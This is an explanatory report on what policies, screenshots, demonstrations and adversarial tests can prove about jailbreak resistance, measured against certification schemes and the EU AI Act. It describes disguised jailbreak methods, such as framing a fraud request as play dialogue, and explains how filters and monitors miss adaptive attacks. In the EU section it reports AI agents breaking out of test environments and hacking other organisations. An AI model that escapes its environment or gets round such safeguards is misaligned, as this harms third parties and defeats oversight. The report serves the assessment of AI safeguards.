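# Compliance evidence for jailbreak resistance: what policies, screenshots, demonstrations and adversarial tests can show

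## Jailbreaks, controls and audit evidence

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, written to make an AI system produce what its safeguards should prevent. An attacker might wrap a forbidden request in a story, or spread it over several messages that each look harmless. Some jailbreaks yield a single answer, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of prohibited behaviour, so the attacker does not need a new technique for each request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. According to Cisco's summary of the 2025 edition, jailbreaks fall under "misuse violations", in which an attacker turns the system's own abilities to harmful ends, for example with prompts that bypass its defences.

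Customers, certifiers and regulators ask companies that sell or deploy AI systems to show that their safeguards resist jailbreaks. Much of the evidence companies provide is documentary, such as a written policy, a screenshot of a filter's settings or a recording of the product refusing a bad request. How much this evidence can prove depends on the claim it has to support. Auditors worked out most of the relevant distinctions before language models existed.

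### The main safeguards

A safeguard is a technical measure against misuse. Products that run on language models mostly rely on some mix of four.

Before release, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it tends to decline similar requests. This refusal training does not guarantee a refusal, and its effect can weaken when a request looks unlike anything in the training examples. An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores each message before the main model receives it and blocks the ones that score as harmful. An output classifier scores the answer before the user sees it, so it can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. Account monitoring works across conversations, usually after the fact. For example, software may flag a customer who has rephrased the same refused request forty times, and staff can then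 investigate and close the account.

Developers combine these measures so that the failure of one need not lead to harm. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Because the measures work together, a test of one part may not show how the whole product behaves. If a tester gets a harmful answer from the bare model, the finished product might still have blocked it. A vendor's demonstration of a working filter does not show what happens to the messages the filter misses.

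### How an audit reaches a conclusion

An audit starts from a criterion, which may come from a law, a contract or a certification standard, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents. The company states a control, which is a requirement together with the measures that should meet it. The auditor gathers evidence about the control and decides whether the company meets the criterion.

A bank might put a customer-service agent on its website to answer questions about cards, accounts and payments. The agent runs on a language model licensed from a developer. One criterion is that the product must not help people commit crimes. To meet it, the bank writes this control: "the agent refuses or blocks requests for help with fraud, including disguised requests." A user might plainly request a script for talking a pensioner into revealing her passcode, or disguise the request by asking for the script as dialogue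 in a play. The control relies on the developer's refusal training, a filter bought from a third company, and a small team that watches for suspicious accounts.

The bank's auditor has to decide how much evidence is needed, and of what kind. Auditors of company accounts decide this under an international standard, ISA 500. Its Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), requires evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness measures its quality, meaning its relevance to the point at issue and its reliability. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The international board responsible for the standard, the IAASB, is revising it. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026)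 includes a new definition of audit evidence and is open for comment until December 15, 2026.

Relevance is the easier of the two qualities to get wrong. In IAASA's example, an auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can test the debts in its books. If the auditor suspects that the company has understated them, the auditor has to check unpaid invoices and later payments instead, because the missing debts are not in the books. The bank's agent poses the same problem. A log of blocked fraud requests can help an auditor find honest customers whom the filter turned away by mistake, but it is a poor place to look for fraud requests that the agent answered, since the filter never caught those.

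The standard gives some rules of thumb for judging reliability, with the caveat that they have important exceptions. Evidence from an independent source is more reliable than evidence from the company, and what the auditor obtains directly is better than what someone else reports. Documents are better than oral accounts, and originals are better than copies or digitised versions, whose reliability may depend on the controls over their preparation.

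Four of the standard's methods for obtaining evidence matter most for the bank:

- **Inquiry** means asking people. The bank's head of security tells the auditor that the filter is on. Inquiry alone is ordinarily not enough to show that a control operates effectively.
- **Inspection** means examining records and documents, such as the fraud policy or the filter's configuration file. Its worth varies with where the document came from and, for internal records, with the controls over producing them.
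- **Observation** means watching somebody else carry out a procedure. It covers only the moment of watching, and people may behave differently because an auditor is in the room.
- **Reperformance** means that the auditor independently carries out a procedure or control that the company originally performed. The bank's auditor would take requests that the bank tested last spring and put them to the agent again.

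Security assessors in and around the US government sort the same activities into three methods from SP 800-53A, NIST's catalogue of assessment procedures: examine, interview and test. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, apply these methods to a rule that only named staff may hold administrator accounts. An assessor can examine the access policy, the list of accounts and the system's settings, interview the administrators, and test the mechanism that enforces the rule. Testing here means exercising the thing under assessment "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior".

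Ross and Pillitteri do not specify how many methods or items from the three lists an assessment should use. They leave organisations to decide which ones supply enough evidence, so an assessor might mark a requirement as satisfied after reading documents and talking to staff, without exercising the mechanism. NIST plainly does not want this. When it published the draft of the catalogue's current revision, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it announced that control assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". Still, the flexibility means that two assessments of the same control can differ a great deal in what they establish.

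### Four claims about a safeguard

When a company states that it is protected against jailbreaks, it may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it would mean for the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | The bank has installed a fraud filter and connected it to the live agent |
| Its design is suitable | A filter of that kind, with those settings, would stop fraud requests if it worked as described |
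| It operated over a period | The filter ran all year, staff reviewed its alerts, and nobody switched it off without approval |
| It withstands an adversary | People who try hard to get help with fraud, and adapt when they fail, do not get it |

Ordinary security audits are good at assessing the existence, design and operation of controls. The most familiar example is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on a service company's controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. AI developers commission these reports too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically disclose such certifications on their public "trust centers".

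A Type 1 report covers the existence and design of controls on a single date. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a typical example, though it has nothing to do with jailbreaks. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its auditor, Insight Assurance, examined the platform METR uses to run those tests. Insight Assurance addressed existence by concluding that METR's description presents the platform "that was designed and implemented as of August 1, 2025". It also concluded that the controls "were suitably designed" as of that date to give reasonable assurance that METR would meet its commitments, "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The opinion therefore assumes that the controls operated effectively.

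Several other features of the report would carry over to an audit of the bank. METR selected the applicable criteria, wrote the description and stated the controls, and the auditor, Insight Assurance, then gave an opinion on them. Insight Assurance also assumed that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied certain controls of its own, and did not examine those. A bank's auditor could treat the developer of the underlying model in the same way, which would leave the refusal training outside the examination. The auditor also listed the inherent limitations of any system of internal control, among them "the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls". That caution is standard in an audit of data handling, but it matters more for a jailbreak safeguard, whose purpose is to prevent circumvention.

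A Type 2 report also covers whether controls operated over a period. That period is usually 12 months but can range from six to 18, according to *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* by the accounting firm Wolf & Company. The auditor does field work on a sample of days across the period, rather than watching throughout, and observes how the company carries out its controls, according to *What is a SOC 2 Audit?* by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice. For the bank, the auditor could pick 25 days and check, for each one, that the filter was running and that somebody reviewed that day's alerts.

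### Why an adversary changes the problem

Sampling days is a sound way to study lapses that happen by themselves. One of METR's controls, for instance, has staff review user access every quarter. Someone may forget a review, but outsiders do not usually hunt for the quarter in which it happened, so a fair sample shows roughly how often the control lapses. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between non-adversarial robustness, which concerns naturally occurring changes such as noise or a shift in the data, and adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to cause bad behaviour. Evidence of one kind of robustness does not establish the other.

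A random sample of conversations can look excellent and still contain no information about how an agent handles disguised requests. Suppose a bank's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, and ten of them are disguised attempts at fraud. An auditor who reads 60 conversations at random has a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten.

Suppose an auditor writes 60 disguised requests, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that all 60 fail is 0.999^60, or about 94 per cent, so the auditor will most likely record a clean result. An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts at the same odds, against the same agent and safeguards, has a 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through, therefore means little until one knows how many attempts the tester made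 and of what kind.

Even that calculation understates the bank's risk, because it treats each attempt as independent. Real attackers learn from wording that nearly worked and adjust it, and once they find wording that works, they can reuse it or pass it on. The agent's average failure rate then hardly matters to them, because they are no longer sending average requests.

Traditional security addresses this difficulty with penetration tests, in which skilled people try to break in. NIST's control on these tests, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, treats the result as a degree of resistance to adversaries "within specified constraints", including time, resources and skills. A test can therefore show that a system resisted a certain team for, say, two weeks, but not that nobody will get in. A SOC 2 report does not necessarily show how the system fared.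 METR's security commitments include penetration tests, but an auditor who confirms that a company ran its annual test has confirmed only that the test took place, so a reader would still need its findings.

In Ross and Pillitteri's example, an assessor can complete the check by comparing every administrator account with the list of permitted staff. Testing a language model for jailbreaks has no such end point, because nobody can list every way of phrasing a request for help with fraud. The results also go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of model behaviour, of the surrounding systems and of governance, and judge that assurance about model behaviour decays fastest, because jailbreaks, prompting strategies and the models themselves keep changing.

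### What the bank's sentence claims

The bank's control reads "the agent refuses or blocks requests for help with fraud, including disguised requests." It describes what the agent does when a request arrives, and the last three words extend that to requests from people trying to get around the safeguards. It is therefore a claim that the agent withstands an adversary. As written, the claim is absolute, so a single disguised request that succeeds makes it false. The sentence contains no direct claim that a particular safeguard exists or is suitably designed, because it mentions no filter or settings. It also mentions no period.

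The bank could show the auditor the filter, an expert's view that the design is sensible, and twelve months of records with no gaps. That evidence would not establish that claim, because a patient fraudster might still get the script for the phone call. A good test result does not replace operating records either, because an agent that resisted a skilled team in March may have run without its filter in April.

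The sentence also lacks the details an auditor would need to test it. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions and according to stated acceptance criteria. The bank has stated the behaviour, but not the version of the agent, the kinds of disguise it has in mind, the effort an attacker may spend or the failure rate it would accept. An auditor has to settle those points with the bank before testing, or else check only that the filter is there.

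## What certification schemes ask to see

A certification scheme supplies ready-made controls and often lists the evidence that would satisfy each one, which leaves a company and its auditor with less work to do in settling criteria. A company in a hurry will tend to supply only the minimum evidence, so a buyer can infer from the certificate only what that minimum shows.

### AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents

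The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, systems that use a model to take actions as well as answer questions. The audit firm Schellman, which assesses companies against AIUC-1, argues that older frameworks were written before concern about such systems was widespread. A developer can retrain a static model that makes mistakes, but by then an agent may already have exposed data or set off a process in another system.

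AIUC-1 covers more than jailbreaks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also lists required safeguards against leaking personal data, mixing up customers' records and infringing copyright. A buyer who cares about jailbreaks therefore has to look at individual controls, each identified by a letter and a number. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the standard changes every quarter. The details of the input-filtering control below come from an unofficial copy from April 2026, and later revisions may differ.

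### The evidence for an input filter

Control B005 covers input filtering. LatticeFlow summarises its aim as using automated moderation tools to block "malicious or policy-violating inputs before processing". *Implement real-time input filtering*, the April copy on myctrl.tools, lists the control as optional, with a 12-month review cycle, so a company can presumably earn the certificate without an input filter. That may be reasonable if another safeguard serves the same purpose, but a buyer cannot assume that a certified agent has an input filter.

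The control has five evidence items, and only B005.1, on configuration, is core. The company should connect a moderation tool that checks messages before they reach the model, decide whether the tool blocks or only warns, and set its confidence thresholds, which are the scores at which it acts. If the bank sets its fraud threshold at 0.9, a message that scores 0.8 goes through to the agent. The typical evidence is a screenshot of these settings from a configuration file, an administrator's dashboard or the code that connects the tool. The screenshot shows the settings at the time it was taken.

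The remaining items are supplemental. The copy introduces them with "may include", where the core item has "should include".

B005.2, the item that bears most directly on design, is a document explaining the choice of tool, the thresholds and the response to each kind of violation. If the bank writes down why it chose 0.9 and which fraud requests score below that, the auditor can examine its reasoning. The screenshot shows only the number, so an auditor who has nothing else must guess whether it is sensible.

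B005.3 is about giving users feedback, although its label, "demonstration", might suggest trying difficult requests on the live product. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the message users see when the filter blocks them, such as an error, a warning or a suggested alternative. The bank could type in one blunt request for help with fraud and file a screenshot of the warning, which would look the same whether or not a lightly disguised request gets through.

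The typical evidence for B005.4, on logs, is again a screenshot. It shows how the logging system captures flagged messages, which details it omits for privacy and how long it keeps the rest. An auditor could learn from it that the bank can investigate blocked requests, but might not read any of those requests.

The item closest to jailbreak resistance is B005.5, a report or dashboard on the filter's performance. It covers false positives (harmless messages the filter blocks) and false negatives (harmful messages it lets through). It should also include changes to the thresholds, with dates and reasons. To count false negatives, the bank needs a set of messages already labelled as harmful. The item does not specify where those messages should come from or whether any should be disguised. A filter could catch nearly every plainly worded fraud request in the bank's set and still miss one rewritten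 as dialogue for a play.

It seems odd to make a settings screenshot core evidence and an error-rate report supplemental. Part of the reason may be that any company with a filter can take a screenshot, but a small one may have no labelled set of attacks for measuring error rates. A more charitable reading is that AIUC-1 does not rely on B005 for evidence of resistance, because other controls require outside tests.

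### The controls that require outside tests

Open Cybersecurity, an unofficial guide to the standard, describes B001 as quarterly red-teaming against prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. The three attacks need different tests, so a large programme of prompt-injection tests might include few tests of jailbreaks by the user.

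C010 to C012 also require third-party testing, focused on what the agent produces. Both sets of controls could apply to the bank's agent, since a fraudster has to get around the safeguards and then receive a usable script. Together, these controls can provide direct evidence about an adversary, which none of the core evidence for B005 does.

F001 and F002 call for preventing misuse for cyberattacks and catastrophic harm, respectively, but they don't specify a test as B001 does. A company might therefore meet them with safeguards that nobody has attacked, unless its outside testers try to get the system to help with those harms. This may not worry a bank much, because people are unlikely to ask its agent for help with a weapon. For a company that offers a general-purpose model, jailbreaks for these purposes could be the most serious, and a buyer would want to know whether the testers tried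 them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the certification process. AIUC first works with the company to fix gaps in its policies, operations and technology. It then runs adversarial scenarios against the system in production. Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms to the standard. A strength of testing in production is that the results reflect all the finished product's safeguards together. A weakness of the process is that AIUC has an interest in the outcome, because it helps prepare the company it tests. AIUC also issues the certificate itself, according to *AIUC-1* on the personal wiki ai-era.pages.dev, whereas in a SOC 2 audit the auditing firm issues the report.

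### How many tests, how often, and what counts as a pass

Companies that hold certificates tend to advertise how much testing was involved. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, reported that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, with tests of the agent's behaviour at least every quarter. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests for aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed. The wiki quotes "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios" for the automation company UiPath. These figures are hard to compare because one scenario may involve a single message or a long series of attempts.

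Test counts also combine many risks. KPMG's 900 tests covered hallucinations (confident false statements), high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. Suppose 150 of the 900 tests on the bank's agent were disguised requests for help with fraud, and each had a one per cent chance of success. The chance that all 150 would fail is 0.99^150, or about 22 per cent. An agent that helps with fraud once in a hundred attempts could therefore pass every fraud test, and the advertised figure would be 900 even though only 150 tests concerned fraud.

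These tests do not appear to have a published pass mark, which is a bigger gap than the uncertainty about numbers. If AIUC allowed a failure rate of five per cent, an agent could fail 45 of 900 tests and pass. If it allowed none, a single failure would delay the certificate until the company fixed the problem. Buyers cannot tell from the certificate alone which is closer to the truth, so they should ask how many jailbreaks were attempted, how many succeeded and what counted as a success.

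Test scenarios based on past incidents are realistic, but a company can prepare for attacks that are already public. Adaptive attacks, which testers keep adjusting to the safeguard under test, are harder to prepare for. A certificate based on replayed incidents therefore supports a narrower claim than one based on adaptive attacks.

Quarterly testing is sensible because results go out of date quickly, and it is four times as frequent as the review of input filtering in the April copy. But if somebody finds a new jailbreak the week after a test, nearly three months may pass before the next test. B002 could help in the meantime because it requires monitoring that detects adversarial inputs, raises alerts and responds in real time. However, this monitoring has to recognise the attack, and an unfamiliar jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation.

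*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reasonably argues that new certifications begin as claims and earn credibility through repeated scrutiny. Publishing the pass mark and failure counts for jailbreak tests would give outsiders something to scrutinise.

### HITRUST's separate scores

HITRUST is an American certification body that began in health care and now has security requirements for AI systems. In its fuller assessments, an assessor scores policy, procedure, implementation, measurement and management separately for each requirement.

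For a requirement to filter harmful requests, the bank would score on policy if it had a written rule, on procedure if it gave staff written steps for applying the rule, and on implementation if it had connected the filter to the live agent. It would score on measurement if it checked how well the filter works, and on management if it corrected the problems those checks revealed.

Separate scores for policy and implementation are more informative than a single verdict. A bank with a polished policy but no filter would score well on policy and badly on implementation, so an assessor could see where the weakness lay. The benefit is smaller for a buyer who sees only the certificate, which doesn't show the separate scores.

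Measurement is the part of the scheme closest to jailbreak resistance. The bank could measure its filter by hiring people to attack it every month, or by counting how many alerts its staff reviewed. Either might earn credit, but only the attacks would show how the filter handles disguised requests. When scoring management, a careful assessor could also ask which successful attacks the bank addressed and whether anyone tried them again afterwards.

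### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls with separate audit guidelines for different kinds of company. The bank would count as an application provider, since it builds a product on somebody else's model, and that model's developer as a model provider.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* explain how to assess control A&A-05, which requires a process for managing audits. The assessor first checks that the audit charter includes AI functions, then reads planning documents to see whether the company audits its AI components during release cycles or separately. The assessor then confirms that those audits cover input and output validation, among other things.

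Input and output validation could well include the bank's fraud filter, but these steps examine the bank's internal auditing. An assessor who followed them could confirm that the filter is in the scope of an internal audit without finding out whether it works. That confirmation is useful if the internal audit is good, but if the bank's auditors only ever collect a screenshot of the settings, it shows only that they collected one.

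*Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, from the same organisation, covers developers. The assessor confirms that policies for model assurance exist and are under version control, and looks for training records and formal approval by senior leaders, such as the chief technology officer. The policies should also cover automated model updates, retraining and machine-learning libraries from other companies.

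When a developer retrains its model, refusals that used to withstand jailbreaks may weaken, and the bank could inherit the change without altering anything itself. A policy that requires an audit after each retraining makes it more likely that somebody will notice. To learn whether the refusals still work, the assessor would need the audit results from the latest retraining as well as the policy.

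These steps concern audit and assurance. The Matrix also has technical security controls, and an assessor who works through them may collect stronger evidence.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, checks how they perform and makes corrections, and a certifier examines whether it actually does this.

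The bank could enter jailbreaks in its risk register, choose a filter as the response, schedule a yearly test and have senior managers review the results. A certifier could trace each of these steps. But the standard does not set a required level of jailbreak resistance, so the bank decides how much risk to accept. In principle, it could keep its certificate even if half of its disguised test requests succeeded, provided that it recorded the problem and dealt with it through the proper process.

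An organisation that looks for failures and responds to them is likely to be a better choice over several years than one that passed a single test and stopped looking. But the certificate describes the organisation rather than the product, which is what a buyer usually wants to know about.

The certification market is young. According to Sensiba, ANAB, an American accreditation body, first accredited an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024. Some companies have since added AIUC-1 certification. KPMG already had ISO/IEC 42001 certification when it announced its AIUC-1 certificate, and Fieldguide had both that certification and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Adding AIUC-1 makes sense if buyers want evidence about both the organisation and the agent, but buyers can mistake several certificates for repeated confirmation of the same fact when each supports a different one.

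### SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined with AIUC to offer combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

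SOC 2 covers security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy, and Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* describes it as technology-agnostic. A company can therefore obtain a SOC 2 report on an AI product without anybody trying to jailbreak it. AIUC-1 adds adversarial tests, which complement the evidence in a SOC 2 Type 2 report of how controls operated over time.

The combination could also improve the evidence for individual controls. To conclude that the bank's input filter operated from January to December, an accountant would need records from across the year, not just a settings screenshot from June, and would probably want to know who had permission to change the threshold. The joint product works this way only if the Type 2 examination covers the AIUC-1 controls as well as the company's ordinary security controls. A buyer should check this first, and then whether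 the report includes the adversarial results.

The AICPA has proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Meanwhile, Journal of Accountancy (2026) notes that technology vendors entering the market have promised "fast and easy" SOC reports. This creates commercial pressure to do less, and adversarial testing would be an obvious place to economise because it takes time and skilled people.

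The table compares the minimum evidence described above with the four claims that a company might make about a jailbreak safeguard.

| Scheme | It exists | Its design is suitable | It operated over a period | It withstands an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, input filtering (B005, April 2026 copy) | Yes, if the company opts in | No; the written rationale is supplemental | No | No |
| AIUC-1, outside testing (B001 and C010 to C012) | Indirectly | Indirectly | No; quarterly snapshots | Partly, for the attacks tried |
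| HITRUST, full five-part scoring | Yes | Partly | Partly, through measurement and management | Only if the company measures by attacking |
| AI Controls Matrix, audit and assurance steps | Policies and audit plans only | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system does | The company judges this | The management system did | No |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Yes, if in scope | Yes, if in scope | No | No |
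| SOC 2 Type 2 | Yes, if in scope | Yes, if in scope | Yes, if in scope | No |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Yes, if in scope | Yes, if in scope | Only if Type 2 covers the safeguard | Partly, for the attacks tried |

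## What laws and regulators ask for

The laws that bear most directly on jailbreaks are the EU's AI Act, California's and New York's laws on the most powerful models, and the American rules on truthful advertising. Most of these start with documents, as the voluntary certification schemes do. If the European Commission doubts the documents, it can test a model itself, while American authorities would usually have to show that a company made a false statement or broke its own published rules.

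### Adversarial testing under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and for the products that companies build on them. The first set applies to the developer of the bank's underlying model. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU that arises from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

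*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A written policy and a screenshot of a filter therefore cannot satisfy it, because the provider has to attack the model and record the results.

The Act is less clear about how thorough the attack must be. The article sets no minimum number of attempts and no maximum failure rate. An explanatory passage in the Act (*Recital 114* in the European Commission's edition) allows internal or independent external testing. A provider could have three employees attack the model for a week and write up the results. The Commission might object that this falls short of the state of the art, but it could not cite a figure in the Act.

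The duty also covers only systemic risks. A script for deceiving one pensioner is unlikely to count as one, so the developer of the bank's model could comply without testing whether the model helps with small-scale fraud. The bank should not treat the developer's compliance as evidence that its own control works.

Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, providers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard has to show the Commission that it has another adequate means of compliance.

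### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed this meant about five to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

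The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific than Article 55. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Safeguards against these risks must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure.

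The more a developer relies on a safeguard, the more testing it needs. Suppose a model could substantially help someone make a chemical weapon, and the developer releases it only because an output classifier catches answers that would give that help. The developer then needs broad and deep tests of the classifier. A developer whose model lacks the relevant knowledge can test its filters more lightly.

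The testers must be at least as good at drawing out harmful behaviour as the attackers the provider has in mind. They also need enough time and computing power and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Providers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the provider has searched properly and found none.

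Before putting the model on the market, the provider sends the Commission's AI Office a report. The parts most relevant to jailbreaks are:

- all evaluation results that help in understanding the systemic risks, with an explanation of how the testers ran and scored each evaluation;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a description of every safety measure, why the provider considers it robust enough, and its limitations;
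- any available reports from the independent evaluators;
- the conditions under which the provider's case for release would no longer hold.

The random samples are a good idea because a provider cannot pick only its most flattering refusals. They also let an official see what the testers counted as an attack and as a success. But five samples are too few to check a failure rate. If jailbreaks succeeded in two per cent of the test conversations, the chance that all five samples would show failed attacks is 0.98^5, or about 90 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more, and with 200 samples the chance of seeing no successful attack would fall to about two per cent.

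Under the chapter, a provider also has to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. If researchers published a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons questions a month after release, and it worked on the model, the provider would almost certainly have to update the report. For its most capable models, the provider generally has to send an updated report at least every six months anyway.

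A policy and a screenshot would fall far short of all this. The chapter's main weakness is that providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and there is no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust". Two providers could get the same test results, follow their own frameworks, and reach different decisions about release. Customers also see much less than the AI Office does. Providers publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The bank might therefore learn that its developer tested for jailbreaks, but not how often they worked.

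### How the Commission can check

The Commission has had formal enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to its FAQ, its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it can use the formal powers if these dialogues are not sufficient.

Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission can then formally request the documentation that a provider had to produce under Article 55, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance. For a jailbreak safeguard, this could include the list of attacks, the full transcripts and the instructions given to whoever scored them.

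*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. It also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A provider that answered questions about jailbreaks with a policy and a screenshot would give the AI Office an obvious reason to find the information insufficient. A credible outside report of a universal jailbreak could lead to an evaluation for systemic risk.

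The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and everything that the provider's own employees can reach, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. The provider must ensure that technical constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. Testers with this access could attack the whole system as a user would, then remove the filters and attack the bare model, which would show how much the filters and the model each contribute to jailbreak resistance.

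The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's access. This is especially useful for jailbreak tests, because a provider that could read the attacks as they arrived could block those exact attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their independence, including any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. If a case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

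Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to three per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently refuses access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that reported a jailbreak success rate of one per cent, but left out a second test in which the rate was 30 per cent, could therefore be fined for the omission alone.

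The Commission has so far moved cautiously, even after a serious and public failure. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, its first formal step was to send both companies information requests in October 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies by early December, although formal investigations might open that month or in January. These incidents were not jailbreaks, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them, because it exempts research.

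### High-risk systems

The AI Act's product rules are strictest for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. The bank's agent answers questions about cards and payments, so it is probably not high-risk. If the bank let the agent assess loan applications, the high-risk rules would probably apply.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake".

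This wording fits a loan applicant whose message tricks the agent into approving the loan well. It fits other jailbreaks less well, because the person typing is often an authorised customer and it is debatable whether an agent that writes a fluent fraud script has made a mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis, interprets the two requirements as demanding resilience against "performance disruptions", a term that also describes a malfunctioning agent better than one that works normally while being misused.

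Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not its robustness. A bank that bought a loan-assessment system could therefore expect to see how often the system is right about ordinary applicants, but might have to ask how it handles dishonest ones.

A policy and a screenshot should still not be enough, because the technical documentation that Annex IV of the Act lists for high-risk systems includes test logs and signed, dated test reports. But a provider might test only for ordinary errors. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes a yes/no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". Tests with blurred scans or missing data would meet that description, even though nobody is trying to deceive the system. The answer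 would also be "yes" whether many attacks succeeded or none did.

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit assessment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. National authorities can inspect the provider's documentation, and can also demand the source code if tests and audits based on the provider's material have proved insufficient. A complaint that applicants had found a reliable way to trick the system would be a good reason for an authority to investigate.

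None of this applies yet. The National Law Review explains that an amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work, and that a system which meets the published standards will have a presumption of conformity. How much that presumption shows about jailbreak resistance will depend largely on whether the standards require adaptive attacks or accept a fixed list of test inputs.

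### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards against them, and uses outside parties to check whether those safeguards work. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

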